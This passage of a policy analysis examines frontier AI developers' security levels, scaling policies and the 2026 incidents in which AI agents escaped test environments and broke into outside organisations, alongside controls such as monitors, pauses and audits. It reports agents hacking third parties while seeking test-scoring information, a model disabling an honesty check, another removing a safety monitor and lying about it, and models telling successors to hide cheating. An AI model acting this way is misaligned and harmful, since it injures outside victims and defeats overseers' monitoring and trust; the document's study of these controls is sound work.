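| 3 | Well-resourced groups that don't work for a state | Google DeepMind, for accelerated research |
| 4 | Most moderately resourced attacks by states | Google DeepMind, for automated research, and Anthropic, as advice to the whole industry |
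| 5 | Determined attacks by the most capable states | Nowhere as a requirement |

Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A company could fit that description and still be unable to stop a capable state. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Gaining access to a model is less serious than copying its weights, but Ladish had warned about attacks through outside companies, describing how Chinese hackers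 stole plans for the F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure companies that worked on it.

These judgements agree, and they place the industry about one level below what Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend for fully automated research. However, none of them is an audit, and the newsletter is obscure.

The gap is expensive to close. Ladish cites RAND's estimate that reaching level 5 could take up to five years of research, and guesses that it would cost a company about a third of its budget. A company that paid this alone would fall behind its rivals. Google DeepMind likewise writes that its recommended levels will have little social value unless the entire field applies them. Engineers made some technical progress in 2026 with a first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

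### Safeguards that companies switched on as a precaution

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not established that the model could. OpenAI took similar precautions in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, and in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity.

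The ASL-3 safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model weights. Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for them in October 2024. Under the plan, access to the weights would be temporary and require approval from more than one person, and fake weights would help catch intruders. The plan also included provenance records under frameworks such as SLSA, which Google had published after SolarWinds. Anthropic activated the safeguards about seven months after publishing the plan, and no known attack with an AI-designed weapon had forced it to act then.

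Releasing a new model probably helped by giving the company's engineers a deadline. But a model can take over more of the company's internal research week by week, with no launch date to make anyone stop and check.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the danger from AI R&D-4 models was sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft. Both arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic published the change, but a standard is weaker than its text suggests if the company can change it about a week before having to meet it.

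Anthropic had fallen slightly short of its promises before. In its first review of the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set to provide the promised safety margin. It judged the extra risk to be minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these failures, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that shorter intervals led to rushed work.

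### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic summarised this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

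Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

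Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a competitor with poor safety measures is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but does not promise one.

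OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have exceptions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may accept a lower security level than it recommends if other developers apply that level to similar models.

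The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, writes in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". It recommends, among other changes, that Anthropic reverse part of the change made in version 3.0, but it also praises the company's framework as comparatively detailed.

Conitzer's game of the flammable house, where each party holds back only if it trusts the other to do so, gives the critics a good argument. An unconditional pledge gave rivals at least one party they could expect to hold back. Conditional promises can also work, as they do for the two airlines, but only if each side can see what the other is doing. AI developers keep most of their internal research secret, so Anthropic may never get the "strong evidence" that its second commitment requires.

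The timing also looks suspicious, because Anthropic ended the pledge two weeks after writing in February that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached the lower research threshold. That finding can't have prompted the new policy, since a complete rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks, but the company had noticed the same difficulty with its previous model. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is worth less than it appears, and the new policy does bring some improvements. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead largely because of what rivals are doing, its board and an internal oversight trust must both approve. These rules improve disclosure, but they don't replace the old pledge's requirement to stop.

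Anthropic had a related reason for not asking for strict laws earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 first. Amodei changed his position after Mythos Preview demonstrated how much damage such models could do to computer security, and now wants compulsory outside testing, including for automated AI research. He also worries that early government action is at least a year behind the technology.

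### Two research systems that changed their own code

Small research projects can learn from a demonstration more quickly. In August 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners presented the AI Scientist, a system that ran experiments and wrote them up as papers. In some runs, it changed its own run settings instead of staying within its limits. The researchers then recommended running it in strict isolation, with restricted internet access.

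In May 2025, Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. The researchers reported that they had run it in isolation, with time limits and human oversight, from the start. In one test, the system disabled a check on its honesty instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. The researchers discovered this because they had recorded every change between versions.

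Isolation therefore went from a recommendation to part of the design in about nine months, and neither system is known to have harmed an outsider. The two projects shared several researchers, so the second could easily learn from the first. Isolation was also easy at this scale. A company with thousands of agents that need data, software packages and shared machines has to allow many more connections, and each one weakens the isolation.

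### What almost nobody was measuring

Thresholds depend on good measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed more than a dozen metrics to show how far AI had taken over AI research and whether people could still oversee it. Its central idea is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap if AI tools help people find errors, or widen it if models produce more code than people can review or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

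| What to measure | Public record by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Companies and outside researchers published many |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Anthropic published some |
| Distribution of computing power | Outside researchers published estimates |
| Errors that escape human review | Little or nothing |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert controls | Scattered cases, no regular counts |
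| What AI systems have permission to do, and how often they make high-stakes decisions | No regular figures |

Companies also published the share of their code that AI wrote, which was 50% of new code at Google. These figures don't show whether anyone checked that code. The paper likewise found much more evidence on what AI systems can do than on the consequences of using them.

Some of the missing figures would be easy to produce. The paper describes lists of AI permissions and records of how researchers spend their time as among the most feasible starting points. Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked would take the most effort. The paper acknowledges that some numbers are commercially sensitive and suggests that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

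Anthropic had set itself the useful goal of collecting logs of all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles. It called this "eyes on everything". Under its policy, such goals are not hard commitments, but the company promises to grade its progress in public. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects, which is still far from having the controls in place.

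### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

At OpenAI, an internal safety group assesses the tests and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. At Google DeepMind, staff can raise an alert threshold if they judge that the model is still far from the level that matters and the risk remains acceptable. The newsletter *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 version as an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

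Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. The policy requires an outside review if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, so the requirement depends on the company's own finding. Since April 2026, the oversight trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and Anthropic can invite one voluntarily.

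Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold twice after the February rewrite, in April and in July. The July revision took effect three days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic recorded and explained both changes. A regulator would probably have needed to correct the wording too, but unlike Anthropic, it would not have had its own model waiting for release.

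The activations of 2025 and early 2026 are still good evidence that a control tied to measured ability can take effect before harm occurs. In each case, the developer could not tell whether its model had reached the threshold and chose to assume that it had. No outsider could have forced that choice, and the public would have had little way of knowing if the developer had chosen otherwise.

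## The 2026 incidents and the controls that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training, tightened controls on their research environments and proposed limits on how AI may build AI. The new containment measures came after the incidents, while the limits were proposed before the harm they address. Almost none of the proposed limits is in force.

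### The break-ins

The OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they left their environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). METR judged that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

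On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three unnamed organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Its staff discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In June, an OpenAI agent had opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Meta announced on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a misconfigured test by Irregular. On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google announced that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

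| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | First control that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June | – | – | – |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI paused research work in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests |
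| OpenAI research model, limited internet access | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models |

A dash marks a date or measure that remains unclear.

No agent in these cases is known to have been building its successor. The cases still matter for AI that builds AI, because a company that can't contain an agent during a test will also struggle to contain one that writes training code and needs access to more of the company's systems.

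Some cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September come closer. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. In another case, an unreleased model told an agent in training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and hide its cheating. The earliest of the six disclosed cases dates from October 2025. OpenAI cautioned that the cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs. In October 2026, the company disclosed that an agent based on its Astra model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

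### How long the developers took to notice

The case for waiting until after an incident to add controls depends on the developer noticing the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to recognise its own agents, and by then the victim had already disclosed the attack. Anthropic announced its earliest break-in three to four months after it happened. Google announced its incident about four months afterwards, and only after a newspaper had asked.

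Outsiders also revealed smaller cases. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, after third parties reported it. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. It then promised to set criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

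OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These notices don't necessarily all involve break-ins, but there are so many that the well-known cases were probably not the first. A control introduced a few weeks after July may therefore have come many months after the first harm.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

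OpenAI had earlier paused a model designed for long tasks, but the pauses after July covered much more.

The company first stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later introduced a more restricted way to run code and decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

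Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence, which OpenAI recognised on 7 August, that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for such a model even without an incident, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The company gave a more general reason in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

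OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access, cut back permanent access rights and expanded monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators then examine anything suspicious. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. ARY News cites as a weakness OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model that detects it is being observed can learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

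These measures soon failed. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* instead links the pause to reports that agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. Both may have contributed to the pause.

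OpenAI then told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the open internet, although OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers had corrected the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it.

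METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its safeguards in production, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

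| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frontier models running code or reaching the internet in research | After the July attack | Resumed case by case, with many projects still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed by the announcement |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | On hold on 18 August | Smaller runs went ahead first, to test behaviour and safeguards |
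| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's external cybersecurity tests | Announced on 31 August | – |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | – |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | Planned for November | Moved to January at the earliest |

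The pauses were short but disruptive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision is a good example of a control working before release, though OpenAI had just had two escapes.

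### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Nuclear plants and aircraft makers use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misbehaviour.

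Requiring a case during training would move an important check earlier and could stop the work while the model is still in isolation. A review before public release comes too late if the model has already spent months writing training code.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation. It resumed training three days after publishing the guidelines, so it probably did not complete a safety case that rigorous first. By 18 November the company was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, use by employees and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The paper also concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and cites the Hugging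 Face attack as evidence that isolation alone is not enough.

Internal safety staff review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That is better than leaving the decisions to the team that wants to train the model. But the review is still mainly internal, unlike in aviation, where an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

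Anthropic's first responses resembled OpenAI's. The company reported in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Because the tests had led to the break-ins, stopping them removed the immediate danger, but the company also lost a source of information about its models.

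In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with employee-like access. OpenAI soon made the same promise, and the White House accord of that month recommended similar steps. The main example so far is METR's work at Anthropic, which produced the estimate that models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, that work ran from 12 August to 29 October, which would mean it began before Amodei's promise. The Straits Times dates the agreement to October.

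*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but argues that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report support this view. Partial access can still help. In the pilot review at OpenAI, assessors found a hole in the monitoring that agents could have used, and finding it in a review is much less harmful than learning about it from an escape.

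The trials of security notices suggest that embedded evaluators would be a stronger control if they could stop a training run as well as report what they find.

### Pachocki's shared thresholds

The controls so far mostly limit what a model can access. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting how capable models may become before monitoring improves.

He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity depends on pᵢ, the probability it gave to the token that came next. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity is L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and the perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have L = 0. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have L = 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

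OpenAI published its own scores, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. The third column below converts each score, L, into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, e⁻ᴸ, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
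| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the abilities in the last column could not be predicted from the scores, and Pachocki warns that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could help produce a rush of improvements in the initial stage of training, faster than researchers can improve their monitoring of models. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written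 reasoning, with further limits to follow.

He did not specify the first limit. Exame points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the proposed ceiling. Sam Altman backed the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's piece also contained no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

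Perplexity is an awkward basis for a rule. Developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so the same score can mean different things at two companies. The gap between the model that began solving open problems and the start of the next range is only 0.06, which leaves little room for such errors. The score also covers only the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) observes that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped very little of that progress.

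Pachocki lists most of these weaknesses himself and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was still a better basis than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to publish the figures, which makes the proposal more credible, but the proposal is not yet a control.

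### Fourteen days

Anthropic went further and adopted a limit. On 30 November, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

Suppose Anthropic trains a new frontier model every 48 days, the time between its releases of 22 September and 9 November, and that the newest model makes research 1.7 times as fast as unaided work, and the previous model 1.5 times. If researchers have to use the older model for the first 14 days, the average falls from 1.7 to about 1.64, a loss of less than 4%. A 60-day wait would be longer than the interval, so no model could help to build its immediate successor. Even the previous model would be unavailable for the first 12 days of each interval, so the average would be 1.5 at most. Release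 dates are only a rough guide to when training ended, and the two speeds are invented, but at present the rule probably slows Anthropic's research very little.

The waiting rule would matter more if the loop became much faster. When each model depends on help from the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows at most six, and a 90-day wait four. Development today would seldom be fast enough to reach these limits.

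Amodei recommends an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He calls Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and says the company may extend it. According to The Straits Times, he argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its rivals did not have to wait too.

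Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI takes six more generations to escape human control, waiting 14 days for each would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its competitors do, and preferably stop.

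He counts the wait only as lost time, although people can use it to test the new model. But 14 days seems short for testing too. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had broken into three organisations, even though those events left traces in its own test records. A fault designed to stay hidden, or one that appears only after a rare trigger, would be harder to find.

### The delay that outsiders can't check

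In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He will extend the delay if safety and security are not good enough by then. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

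WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which may suggest that investors did not see the plan as a heavy cost, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds were also due to buy the shares.

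Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same problem, since the company draws the line between capabilities research and safety research. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge that line, but it does not promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which projects used the new model.

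Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, gives some independent reason to believe in the delay. In it, the company had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Even this sceptical blogger therefore believes that the company delayed something.

No such document covers the 14 days, though compliance would be fairly easy to verify. Anthropic could keep a record, which its models can't access, of every job that uses a new model, and let an embedded evaluator inspect it. The evaluator would still have to decide whether a project that improves both safety and capability was allowed, but could at least confirm that the model had not spent its first week working on its successor.

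### Making researchers explain what they approved

A waiting period helps only if people understand the work well enough to use the time. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposed a way to test whether they do.

An independent auditor, preferably one embedded in the company, picks a piece of research, such as a change to a training method or an experiment and its conclusions. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, how it works and how they produced it, and they must know the results well. They have to explain why a model behaves as it does only as far as the field as a whole can.

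If they fail, they must stop work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until they fix the gap, though they can appeal. After a pattern of failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything and could have to withdraw earlier releases.

The proposal responds to a change in how people work. At Anthropic, a person can approve work that Claude "leads" even if that person doesn't understand it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code was growing while people wrote fewer review comments per line. This is indirect evidence of weaker review, because fewer comments may sometimes mean cleaner code.

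Because the audits sample the work, they are better at detecting a general decline than a single bad change. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its contributions, 15 randomly chosen audits have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 2%, the chance falls to 26%. A researcher could also explain a design perfectly and still miss a small fault that an AI system hid in it. Audits would therefore have to supplement code review and monitoring.

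Nobody has yet shown that such audits improve safety, and they would slow companies' research noticeably every week. But they set a clearer stopping point than a measure of productivity does. They also apply before a model is released, which is when the most recent incidents happened. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes continued work depend on such a test.

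### Early for one danger, late for another

Whether these controls are early or late depends on the harm. They are late for agents that break out of their environments. Sakana AI's researchers had recommended strict isolation for a much weaker system in 2024, so the danger was already known. OpenAI and Anthropic had some isolation and monitoring before July, but they made the largest improvements only after their models had harmed outsiders.

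The waiting period and the audits for faults that pass from one model to the next come after a demonstration of the problem. In OpenAI's own cases, models left instructions for later versions, though nobody is known to have been harmed by an inherited fault.

People have proposed controls on runaway self-improvement before it has caused any harm. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without people, and no outside evidence contradicts him. However, none of these controls is in general use. By early December, one company had adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, while Pachocki's thresholds and the comprehension audits were still proposals. The controls could still come into general use only after harm has occurred.

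Amodei says the pretraining delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". This rules out a hidden accident as the reason, but events since July may still have influenced the decision. Anthropic had found three break-ins by its own models, its chief executive had called for a slower pace, and outsiders were inspecting its research. A company in that position can postpone a training run more easily than it could have in the spring. Still, the stated purpose of the delay, to protect Anthropic's model weights before anyone stole them, fits early action well.

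Pachocki also bases his proposal on a forecast about 2027. But Exame traces his call for restraint to *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published on 6 September, after the Hugging Face attack had made the risks familiar.

### One year without a comparison group

A record of one year can show the order of events and how quickly people reacted, and it can disprove sweeping claims. Anthropic's delay suggests that developers sometimes slow down without an accident forcing them to, and OpenAI's second escape suggests that one accident is not always enough to fix the problem.

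It is much weaker evidence of what caused the changes, because too much else changed at the same time. Models became more capable, METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, employees signed an open letter, and the government issued an accord in September and guidance in October. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have led a company to tighten its controls in the autumn.

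The August slowdown is an example. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards once Astra might have reached the Critical level, and that point came less than three weeks after the company traced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have adopted some of the same measures in August without the attack, but it might also have judged the evidence on Astra differently if its agents had not just broken into another company.

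The weakness each control addressed gives limited evidence of whether an incident led to it. OpenAI's first step was to close the route agents had used to reach the internet from a research environment, so the incident very probably caused that change. It less clearly led to a limit on perplexity, which would not have kept the July agents in their environment.

Comparing companies helps less because Meta and OpenAI differ in too many ways to serve as a treatment group and a control group. Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August, and two weeks later PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. This suggests that an incident alone does not make a developer pause, but the incidents themselves were different. Meta's involved one company and an outside tester, while OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents and a very public victim.

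If no AI system runs out of control in 2027, that will be weak evidence that Anthropic's 14 days alone were the reason, because models may still have been unable to build their successors without people.

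## Laws and government rules before and after the incidents

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed American policy. He called such disasters "focusing events", meaning sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or could have caused more, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Congress usually paid attention soon afterwards but passed new laws much less often, mainly when an organised group already had a proposal ready.

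Seismologists and engineers had campaigned for years for preventing earthquake damage. Few did the same for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for hurricane victims. Congress had been debating oil-spill bills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed one 17 months later.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, because officials and the public heard about it at almost the same time. Anthropic's break-ins began in April but couldn't draw attention until the company found them. If AI follows Birkland's pattern, bills should have appeared within weeks, but only controls that someone had already drafted should have become law.

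### Disclosure laws before July

California's legislature passed a fairly strong bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before any such incident. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the bill would have made developers liable for "critical harms" their models caused and required them to build in a way to shut the models down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Several other governments took a similar approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks.

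| Measure before the attack | Date | Status | Does it cover systems used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Mostly not, since the Act covers models on the EU market |
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 | Partly |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | Binding from January 2027 | Probably in part, since it resembles SB 53 |
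| Six-nation guidance on AI agents | May 2026 | Voluntary | – |
| NIST workshop on AI incidents | May 2026 | Discussion only | No rules |
| Presidential order on advanced AI security | June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026 | Binding | – |

A dash marks a point that remains unclear.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. But each company sets its own safety standards.

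The state laws also fit the July attack poorly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Californian and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, unless a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under such a definition could have depended on how officials read that exception.

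Attention was rising before July. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed such worries and tried to override state AI safety laws. On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Mythos announcement had therefore helped to produce the scheme before the public knew of any of the summer's break-ins.

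### Two bills in two days

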